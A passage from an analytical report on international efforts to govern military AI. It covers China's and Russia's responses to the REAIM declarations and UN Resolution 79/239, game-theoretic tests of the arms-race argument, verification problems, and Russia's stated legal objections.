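| Political Declaration | Not mentioned | – | Acknowledged |
| Bans, inspections, penalties | None | None | None |

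Ruben Brekelmans, by then the Dutch defence minister, said that the first summit had been about "creating shared understanding" and the second was moving towards action. The Seoul Blueprint does go further in some areas, covering weapons, the use of force and nuclear arms, which the 2023 text avoided. RSIS (2025) identifies nuclear control, legal reviews and data governance as the Blueprint's most promising points. On data, though, the Blueprint is weaker than the 2023 text. Endorsers had affirmed that armed forces should set up data protection and quality controls from the design phase on, but in 2024 they acknowledged only a need for more discussion.

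Most of what was new should have caused China little trouble, since it already accepted humanitarian law in this field, called for human control of weapons and warned of an arms race. Three additions look more awkward. The first is the nuclear passage, and the second is the paragraph on irresponsible actors, which a government could cite in defence of export controls. That paragraph does add that such measures should not undermine fair access to non-military AI, and China's own 2021 paper had supported measures against the spread of the technology, but Chinese diplomats were complaining about technology barriers at almost every opportunity. The third is the paragraph acknowledging the Political Declaration, which China had turned down the year before. The Declaration appears there in a long list that also includes the Geneva group and two UN disarmament bodies, so endorsing the new document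 would not have meant adopting the Declaration.

### The nuclear passage

In paragraph 5, endorsers call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" over every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They add that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. "Executing" a decision covers the steps from an order to a launch. "Informing" one covers earlier steps, perhaps including the use of software to analyse satellite warnings of an incoming missile. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted the passage without the words about informing and executing decisions, which made the commitment look simpler than it is.

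Several outlets presented China's refusal as a refusal of this passage, including in the titles of GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) and Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. Chinese officials did not describe it that way. Asked about the summit on 11 September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning spoke of prudence, "AI for good" and multilateralism, and claimed that China's principles were well recognised by other parties. Her answer, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention nuclear weapons or that China had declined the text. The Chinese television station that put the question to her had not asked about the refusal either.

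The head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun of the ministry's arms control department, had told the summit that countries, especially major powers, should be prudent, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), which carried his remarks, accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" the missing endorsement but did not explain why it was missing.

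The nuclear passage may still have contributed to China's refusal. China is a nuclear power, and in 2025 it abstained on the General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command. But the passage cannot explain both of China's refusals, because China had also declined the Political Declaration, whose final version has no nuclear measure. And on 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If China objected to paragraph 5, it was probably to how much "informing" covers, or to accepting such a commitment at another country's summit, rather than to the principle of human control. China's later explanations concern who makes the rules more than they concern nuclear weapons.

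Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested a more general reason for caution. He told Reuters that going "too fast, too soon" carried a high risk that many countries would not want to engage. About a third of the governments present did not sign on, so China's decision was far from unusual.

### What Russia's absence shows

Russia could have endorsed either summit text later, since the Call invites everyone to join and the Blueprint invites all states, but it endorsed neither. This is weak evidence of what it thought of the texts, because even a government that agreed with every paragraph might refuse to sign after the hosts had excluded it over a war it was still fighting.

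The Political Declaration is a slightly better test, because Jenkins invited all states to join and said that Washington was "open to engagement with any country". Russia's absence from it comes closer to a refusal. But the United States was arming Ukraine at the time, so Russia had reason to avoid an American initiative whatever its content. Jenkins also spoke at a conference that excluded Russia, and a general invitation made there is much weaker than a direct approach to Moscow.

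If Russia had been invited, it would probably have declined the Blueprint, since in 2021 it had called even talks about rules of conduct premature. Its response to the Call to Action is harder to guess. Russia had accepted the 2019 principles in Geneva, which include the full application of humanitarian law and a legal check on new weapons, and the Call is weaker on both points. On content alone, Russia could have signed it. By excluding Russia, the organisers avoided giving a platform to a state that was waging a war of aggression, but they lost the chance to find out how it would respond. They also gave Moscow an argument about legitimacy, which it later used in its written case against the summits.

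Brekelmans said in Seoul that "we will never have the whole world on board" and that states that do not comply pose a complicated dilemma. Russia was outside partly because the hosts had not invited it.

### Resolution 79/239, where Russia had a vote

In October 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the General Assembly. It had 22 original sponsors, including the United States, according to the UN General Assembly. More than 60 delegations had co-sponsored it by the time the First Committee voted, according to the Dutch representative, cited in the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

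Resolution 79/239 is less demanding than the Blueprint. In it, the UN General Assembly affirms that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage, from design to decommissioning. The Assembly encourages states to assess the technology's effects, hold exchanges on responsible use and give developing countries voluntary help. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report, and invites humanitarian organisations, companies and scientists to contribute theirs. Like the three declarations, the resolution contains no bans, inspections or penalties.

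The Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. China voted in favour, and Russia and North Korea voted against. The official record of the UN General Assembly shows that Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained and 27 members did not vote. Belarus and Iran abstained even though they are close partners of Russia.

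China's vote narrows down what it had objected to in Seoul. The resolution it supported in December includes the Blueprint's phrase about human judgement and control over the use of force, and most of its list of dangers, from an arms race to a lower threshold for conflict. The resolution omits the nuclear passage and the measures against irresponsible actors, and it refers to UN bodies and the Geneva group instead of the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration. China's objection in September must therefore have concerned one of the omitted points, the forum, or the Blueprint's extra detail on matters such as testing and legal review. This inference is weakened by the fact that voting for a report commits a government to even less than signing a declaration.

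China gave no formal explanation of its vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists eight states that explained their votes on this draft, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Egypt, but not China. The closest China came was a speech its disarmament ambassador gave to the same committee a few weeks earlier. Shen (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*, supported international efforts to regulate military AI and a "due role" for the United Nations, and opposed "forming exclusive groups and creating technological barriers". A resolution open to all 193 UN members fit both the call for a UN role and the objection to exclusive groups. On technological barriers, China had brought its own resolution to the session, on peaceful uses of technology, and it passed with 53 votes against.

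The votes on individual paragraphs, which Russia, Iran and Israel had requested, show more clearly what Russia opposed. Nobody in the Assembly voted against the paragraphs affirming that international law applies to military AI, or against the one encouraging states to address its opportunities and challenges. Five paragraphs drew two opposing votes each. Reaching Critical Will gives only the totals, but the two were very probably Russia and North Korea, which cast the only two votes against the resolution as a whole. One of the five paragraphs requests the Secretary-General's report. The other four are the only ones in the resolution that contain the word "responsible", as in "responsible application of artificial intelligence".

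That is unlikely to be a coincidence. In a debate on outer space at the same session, Russia attacked the concept of "responsible behaviour" as "outright damaging", according to *From the Ashes of the First Committee* (Acheson, 2024). Russia objected that such norms leave room for placing weapons in space, and it wanted new law that went beyond existing obligations. Acheson, who campaigns for disarmament, contrasts this with Russia's position in Geneva, where it has argued for years that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. The contrast is fair, and it suggests that Russia judges each proposal by its effect on Russia's own position and has no general principle against new rules.

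Other Russian statements from those weeks suggest that Russia objected to the sponsors and the forum. On 6 November it voted against the separate draft on autonomous weapons because the draft pursued "an unacceptable goal", according to the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). In December, days before the Assembly's vote on military AI, Russia warned the Security Council against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

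Russia still took part in the process that followed the vote. When the Secretary-General asked for governments' views under the resolution, Russia sent a paper that noted the text's adoption and expressed interest in "further substantive discussion" at the relevant international venues.

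## The race argument, set out as a game and tested

A common explanation for Russia's and China's absence from the declarations is that great powers cannot accept limits on a technology in which they compete, and that a state in their position can only run faster than its competitor. This race argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Military AI gives a decisive edge to whoever gets ahead in it.
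2. Rivals will not stop developing it.
3. If a rival promised to stop and then cheated, nobody would see it.
4. Limits therefore slow only the side that keeps them.

The argument depends on all three premises. If the edge were small, falling behind would do a state little harm. If rivals were willing to stop, the state could stop too without falling behind. And if it could detect cheating in time, it could keep to a limit until the other side broke it, then resume its programmes.

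### Who makes the argument

Vladimir Putin gave the best-known version of the first premise in 2017, when he said the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard quotes him alongside Xi Jinping, who called for "mastery across all core AI technologies", and an American pledge to do "whatever it takes" to lead. According to another Belfer Center paper, Putin spoke a few months after China published its national AI plan in July 2017. These statements are about the value of leadership, and a government could believe all of them and still want an agreement if it thought its rivals would keep it.

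Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, added the second premise in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office. She thought trying to stop progress would be a mistake, because China was working hard to surpass the United States in military AI and would have a much more powerful military if it succeeded. She said the Pentagon therefore had to speed up "its adoption of responsible AI", but she did not ask it to drop its safeguards.

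Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, came closer to that in a January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He told the department to expect a long race in military AI, in which "speed wins", and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", a phrase he did not explain. He named testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. As Singh (2026) observes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Hegseth took the race for granted. He also did not consider whether China might accept limits.

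Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the race argument most fully in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by an American think tank. They believe that China favours AI arms control because it is behind in advanced models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it, and because it "intends to cheat". They expect the United States to obey a treaty because its courts and laws enforce treaties, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China does. They compare the cheating they expect from China to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They conclude that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way for the United States to stay ahead.

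At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, accepted much of the race argument but not its conclusion that a race rules out restraint. He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), he added that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and that "the two go hand-in-hand".

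### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Each scores the possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the table, A's score comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
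| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so A does not have to guess what B will do. B reasons in the same way. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A promise beforehand would not help, because each state would do best to make the promise and then race.

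But armed forces choose repeatedly. They set budgets every year and watch each other, so a state can punish a rival's cheating later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round relative to the present one. Suppose both sides begin with restraint, and each switches permanently to racing once it sees the other cheat. Let k be the number of rounds before the victim notices the cheating.

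Lasting restraint brings 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 4 for k rounds and 2 in every round after that, which adds up to (4 − 2δ^k)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

| Rounds before anyone sees the cheating (k) | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
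| 10 | 0.93 |

If a round lasts a year and both governments value each year's payoff at 0.9 of the previous year's, restraint can survive when cheating stays hidden for six years, but not seven, so inspectors do not have to catch it immediately. If cheating never comes to light, δ^k falls towards zero and restraint fails, which is why people who make the race argument insist on the third premise.

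The size of the advantage from cheating also matters. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the fraction on the right would rise from 1/2 to 7/8, and δ would have to be about 0.96 when cheating takes three rounds to detect. If it were worth only 3.2, a δ of 0.55 would be enough. In the extreme case, a state that cheats gains so much that its rival can never respond. With no later rounds in which to punish the cheating, the two states are back in the single-round game.

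These thresholds depend on invented scores, and no government's δ is known. The calculation also shows only that restraint can last, since two states that both expect a race will go on racing, however patient they are. And because the rule in this example makes a state race permanently after one apparent violation, a false alarm would end the agreement just as a real violation would. Actual governments can respond more gradually, for example by resuming one programme and offering to stop again.

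### The assurance game and the security dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most prefers to race alone. Some governments may want that, but others may be building military AI mainly because they fear being without it. If so, they are playing an assurance game, in which joint restraint is now worth 4 and racing alone 3, while a joint race is still worth 2 and lone restraint 1.

Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p. Restraint then gives A an average of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, while racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint pays if 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 1/2. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent will race, while one with the same preferences that puts it at 60 per cent will not. Promises are useful in this game because neither side gains by cheating a partner that keeps its word. Even a declaration without legal force might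 help if it raised p from 0.4 to 0.6.

International relations scholars call the fear that drives such a race the security dilemma. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Paul Scharre, the American expert on autonomous weapons, thinks the term fits military AI better than "arms race" does. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), he adds a qualification from the scholar Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure is not always bad for a state, since it may deter an attack. It does harm if the rival's response leaves the first state no safer than before, or less safe. Glaser thinks arming is sometimes rational even so, and that at other times a state would do better with restraint or arms control.

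Scharre's historical example is poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared that France was ahead. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. With AI, he worries most about speed. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to "Terminators" that decided faster, "even if they're bad". Each state might automate a little more to keep up with the others until wars escalated faster than any leader could follow. Stock markets have had a similar problem with high-speed trading. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war in the same way.

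### What a race does to safety

Scharre also fears a "race to the bottom on safety", in which armies put AI systems into service before they finish testing them. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes killed 30 American service members during its development. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Fear of a foreign rival could create similar pressure. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that China's army might take more risks in testing because it feels that it is behind.

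Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its system then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

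Two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. The leader's safety level is s, and e is the enmity between the teams. The other team can overtake only if it chooses a safety level below s − d, which would give it a score of just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, it scores s(1 − e). It will therefore try to overtake if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), that is, if s is greater than d/e. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level at or below d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), its safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to 40 per cent, and if enmity is 0.3 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

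In this model, more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, information increases it too, because teams that know the race is close have a reason to cut safety further. This complicates the usual advice that rivals should be more open with each other. Openness about whether a rival is keeping an agreement makes restraint easier in the repeated game, but openness about who is ahead may make a race more dangerous. However, the model has one final prize, while armies buy many different systems over decades. A disaster in the model also harms every team equally, while a drone accident would mostly harm people nearby.

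Accidents can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a state that races has a 30 per cent chance of an accident that reduces its score to zero. Racing alone is then worth 2.8 on average instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint. Racing together is worth 1.4, still more than the 1 from restraint alone. Each state now prefers restraint if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to show restraint. With these scores, the game is an assurance game when the accident risk is between 25 and 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

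Experts disagree about whether speed is itself the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. In it, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states do not know what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Her argument depends on openness, but militaries usually keep their best systems secret.

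### Is the edge decisive?

AI can help a military without giving it a decisive advantage. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, doubts that even AGI would let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, or build a nearly perfect defence, and it could not test either plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other means of delivery. The United States, Russia and China all have nuclear weapons, so Fearon's argument applies to the three states that matter most here.

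It does not cover everything they might fight about. An advantage that is useless for disarming China could still matter in a war over Taiwan, or to Russia in Ukraine. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A mistaken belief that one side could disarm the other can therefore still cause a race. A government that thought its rival was about to find a way to disarm it might even attack first, though the rival had no chance of succeeding.

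Having the best technology is also different from using it well. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that leading American laboratories were perhaps six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military was five years behind the laboratories, "maybe more like 10". On those figures, a one-year lead in the laboratory "means nothing" on the battlefield. FPRI (2026), an American think tank, likewise describes China's military progress as a contest over adoption. Hegseth's strategy is meant to close the gap by requiring suppliers to make new models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. If that works, a laboratory's lead will matter more than Scharre thought, though the forces will still have to learn how to use each new model.

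If the contest is about adoption, some limits may even help. An army that tests its systems properly and trains people to understand them may adopt AI more slowly at first but use it better later. The measures in the Political Declaration were of this kind.

### Will rivals refuse to stop?

None of the three powers shows any sign of abandoning military AI. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring American drone operations together, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). China and Russia have had their own programmes for years.

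Whether this makes it an arms race depends on the definition. Scharre uses Michael Wallace's from 1979, which requires abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by competition between them. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal, and put growth in an arms race above 10 per cent and possibly as high as 25. Military AI came nowhere near meeting this definition in 2021. The best estimate Scharre could find for American spending on AI research was $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which the interviewer, Rodriguez, dates to October 2025, Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent, which he said was "not even a priority".

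The sums have changed since then. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that had received $225.9 million the year before. The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the current budget. Growth of that size would be far above Wallace's threshold.

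These numbers may mislead for several reasons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all the department's unmanned programmes together, so some of the increase comes from regrouping. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the base budget. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth was still asking Congress in October for $50 billion through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget laws. Drones also don't necessarily use AI, since a person can steer one by remote control.

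The wider budget is also mixed evidence. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee called its recommendation the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history after inflation, but put the total at 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average. The committee cited threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also shallow munitions stocks and slow factories, which have little to do with a race in AI. Scharre's spending case is therefore weaker than when he made it, but the American request alone cannot meet Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth on both sides.

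Even if Scharre is right about the term, his argument does not refute the premise, because a state can refuse to stop without spending abnormal amounts. The premise has a more serious weakness in the word "stop". Flournoy warned against trying to stop progress, and Dodge and Hochberg argue against a treaty that would limit advanced AI, but the declarations of 2023 and 2024 did not ask anyone to stop. A government may be determined to build autonomous drones and still be willing to keep AI out of one particular decision. In November 2026, by the American account, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work, so the agreement is evidence that they are willing to discuss a limit, but not that they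 have set one.

Some limits, such as a requirement that operators can switch a weapon off, also benefit the state that adopts them, whatever its rival does. Scharre says that the Chinese officers he has talked to are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it. This contradicts a belief he often hears in Washington, that an authoritarian government will automate more because it distrusts its people. His evidence is anecdotal, and officers who meet foreign experts may not be typical. But the race argument is no reason to refuse a limit that makes a force more reliable.

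### Can anyone see cheating?

This is the strongest of the three premises. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can draft a legal document and then help with a cyberattack, without any change that an inspector could count. The important resources are computing time, skilled engineers and the trained model, which is a file that people can copy. They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this passage, and that they edited it. Rules on weapons face the same difficulty. A drone that chooses its own target may look exactly like one with an operator, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

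Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reach a similar conclusion in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, placing AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that inspectors can recognise, but military and civilian AI are closely connected and often work the same way. An inspector who saw enough to catch a cheat would also see military and commercial secrets, so states would refuse inspections. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware, watermarks that others can check, or particular safety protocols. Rivals could then make rules about those systems without inspecting all AI. Nobody has yet built such an arrangement, and a state that wanted to cheat could leave the markings off.

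Yet the argument works only if the premise is very strong. In the repeated game, restraint can hold if cheating is discovered before it has gained the cheater enough to be worthwhile, even if inspectors do not see everything. Spies, hackers, satellites and captured weapons all provide information without anyone's consent, and Scharre thinks that secrets are becoming harder to keep as more of them are stored on computers. He also says that software is much harder to compare than ships or tanks, because a state may not find out whose drone swarm is better until the two fight. A state may therefore learn from intelligence that a rival has a programme long before it learns how well the programme works.

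Dodge and Hochberg's own policy casts further doubt on their pessimism about verification. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and cloud access to them. To enforce that, governments would have to know where chips are and who uses them, which is much of what they would need to verify an agreement on computing power. Dodge and Hochberg admit that present controls leak badly. If governments cannot close the leaks, the policy fails along with arms control, but closing them would make verification less hopeless than they claim.

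### What signing costs

A treaty banning a useful weapon would put a government in the position the race argument describes, because complying would mean giving up the weapon. The 2023 and 2024 texts contained no bans or inspections, so in the game's terms a government could sign them and still race.

Suppose signing lowers a state's payoff by c. A state that signs and races gets 4 − c if its rival holds back and 2 − c if its rival races, compared with 4 and 2 if it races without signing. The race argument doesn't establish how large c is. Suppose signing also makes the rival slightly more likely to hold back, raising the probability by q. A racing state gets 2 more points when its rival holds back than when its rival races, so it should sign if 2q is greater than c. If c is close to zero, even the most cynical racer has a reason to sign. A government that "intends to cheat" has an even stronger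 reason, and would sign any agreement it was offered.

The race argument alone is therefore a poor explanation of a refusal to sign, and it also fits the record poorly. The United States endorsed both summit texts and launched the Political Declaration while it competed with China in military AI. China endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023 but declined the Blueprint in September 2024. Its rivalry with the United States was about as intense on both dates, so that rivalry alone cannot explain why its answer changed. Russia voted against Resolution 79/239, which asked for little more than discussions and a report, neither of which could slow Russia's weapons development.

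The argument does much better at explaining why the texts are so weak. Governments that fear falling behind will write documents they can sign without slowing down. The argument may also explain some of governments' hesitation as the texts become more specific. Only 35 of the 85 states in A Coruña signed on the day. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Some delegates instead blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which has nothing to do with a race against Russia or China.

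Defenders of the race argument can reply that c is larger than it looks. Signing puts a state's reputation at risk, since opponents can quote the text whenever the state seems to depart from it. The state may also lose useful ambiguity. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* thinks the United States stayed out in A Coruña partly to avoid demands for transparency about autonomous weapons and AI in battlefield decisions. Mark Tsagas writes in The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) that states fear that merely accepting a definition of autonomous weapons could restrict their forces. But the A Coruña text gives states wide discretion. It asks them to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security", and each state decides what that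 allows. Dozens of governments with armed forces of their own judged these drawbacks acceptable.

A better reply is that weak texts may lead to strong ones. CNAS (2022) lists three ways to carry out arms control: treaties, non-binding instruments, and customary international law, which develops from what states do over time. A state that endorses principles today may find in ten years that other governments treat them as law. International lawyers also recognise that a "persistent objector", a state that openly opposes a custom while it is forming, may avoid being bound by it. A government that dislikes the law likely to result therefore has a sound reason to reject even harmless principles, and Russia's regular votes against the resolutions are consistent with this. Binding rules are a long way off, however. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in CIGI's *Prospects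 Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, warned in February 2026 that talks on them could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". The reply also doesn't explain China's position well, because China had been asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2016, although it wanted a very narrow one.

The last reply is that signing constrains democracies more than their rivals. Dodge and Hochberg make this point about treaties, but it could apply to declarations as well. In a democracy, officials may turn a declaration into regulations, and journalists and members of parliament can ask whether the armed forces are following them. The Chinese and Russian governments face much less of this pressure. If this difference determined who signed, democracies should have stayed out and China and Russia should have signed, since they could have constrained their rivals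 while barely constraining themselves. In 2023 and 2024 nearly the opposite happened. The American refusal in 2026 fits the reply better, but being a democracy had not stopped the United States from endorsing the two earlier texts.

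## Russia's stated reasons, from its own papers of 2024 to 2026

Russia has set out its objections in writing three times since the first declarations appeared. In 2024 it answered a request from the UN Secretary-General for views on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it answered a similar request about military AI as a whole. In June 2026 it sent a working paper to the informal exchanges in Geneva. It submitted all three papers even though it had voted against each of the resolutions that led to them. In the papers, Russia argues from law, procedure and fairness, and never says that it must keep up with a rival. Much of what it recommends for controlling such weapons resembles what is in the declarations.

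### What Russia accepts and rejects

In 2025 Russia repeated long passages from its 2024 paper, replacing "LAWS" with "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies". It therefore applied arguments about one kind of weapon to a much larger class of equipment.

In both papers, Russia holds humans responsible for using force. The official who assigns a mission to such a system and orders its use must answer for the decision, and must know enough about how the system works. Developers and manufacturers answer for their own decisions. The controls must let "a human operator or the upper-level control system" change what the weapon is doing or switch it off partly or completely. Russia does not say whether a person must run the "upper-level control system", so the phrase might allow one machine to supervise another.

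Russia then lists ways to keep control of a weapon without operating it directly, and ways to reduce risk. Many have counterparts in the Political Declaration, which Russia did not join.

| Subject | Political Declaration (2023) | Russia's papers (2024 and 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Throughout a system's life | At all stages of the life cycle, including in realistic conditions |
| Limits on use | Explicit, well-defined uses | Limits on target types, duration, area and scale |
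| Personnel | Training in the system's limits | Only people who have mastered the procedures |
| Failure | Safeguards, such as switching a system off | Deactivation, and emergency termination on the operator's command |
| Legal reviews | One way to stay within the law | Accepted, but each state chooses its method |
| Documentation | Methods and data that a state's own personnel can audit | Traceability and explainability rejected as concepts |
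| Bias | Active steps to minimise it | Not mentioned |
| Publicity | Release of "appropriate information" | Voluntary exchange |

Russia is more specific than the declaration about limits on targets, area and duration. But it lists these limits as options from which each state may choose, and it makes no commitments to other states.

Most of the terms that Russia rejects come from other governments' proposals. In 2024 it again objected to "meaningful human control", and in 2025 it also objected to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", for the same reasons as in 2021. Yet its own list of controls begins with "increased reliability and fault tolerance". In June 2026 Russia counted reliability among the advantages of military AI, shortly after dismissing it as subjective.

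Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached a result, and explainability means that people can understand why. Both support the responsibility that Russia accepts. If a drone hit an ambulance and nobody could find out whether the commander set the wrong limits or the software mistook the vehicle for an army truck, a court could not judge the commander fairly. Russia does not make the better objection that nobody can fully explain the decisions of large neural networks, and that a strict rule might therefore exclude systems that make fewer mistakes than people do.

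Russia's language on ethics has hardened. In 2024 and 2025 it held that the principles of humanity, public conscience and human rights could not be the "absolute and sole sufficient condition" for a ban, which left room for them as one reason among several. In 2026 it said that bringing ethics and human rights law into the dialogue at all was "counterproductive". In *Военный искусственный интеллект* ("Military Artificial Intelligence"), a set of lecture slides from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, Kozyulin writes more bluntly that ethics, human rights and human dignity are "taken into account, but not discussed".

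The phrases about humanity and public conscience come from the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. It protects people in cases that no treaty covers. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, lists the clause among the existing rules that Russia considers sufficient. Russia thus uses it to argue that the law needs no additions, but gives it little weight when others cite it to support limits.

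### Existing law and the missing definition

Russia's main argument against new rules is still that humanitarian law already covers weapons with AI, because it places duties on the people who use them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Russia points out that the article prescribes no method and does not require states to publish the results. Russia sees no need for a universal procedure for these reviews, though it would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice.

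Russia weakened its argument that existing law is enough when it wrote, in its June 2026 paper, that a unified understanding of how the law applies to military AI is "a necessary precondition for the States to fulfill their obligations". Governments do not have such an understanding. Austria and Pakistan find a duty of human control in existing law, and the United States does not. If states need a unified understanding to obey the law, the law is not yet enough, even if an agreed interpretation would solve the problem without a treaty.

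Weapons reviews have a similar weakness. Each state judges its own weapons and may keep the result secret, so outsiders cannot tell a thorough review from a formality. The United States has never ratified the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty rule. Russia wants every state to join the protocol, which would make Article 36 binding on all of them.

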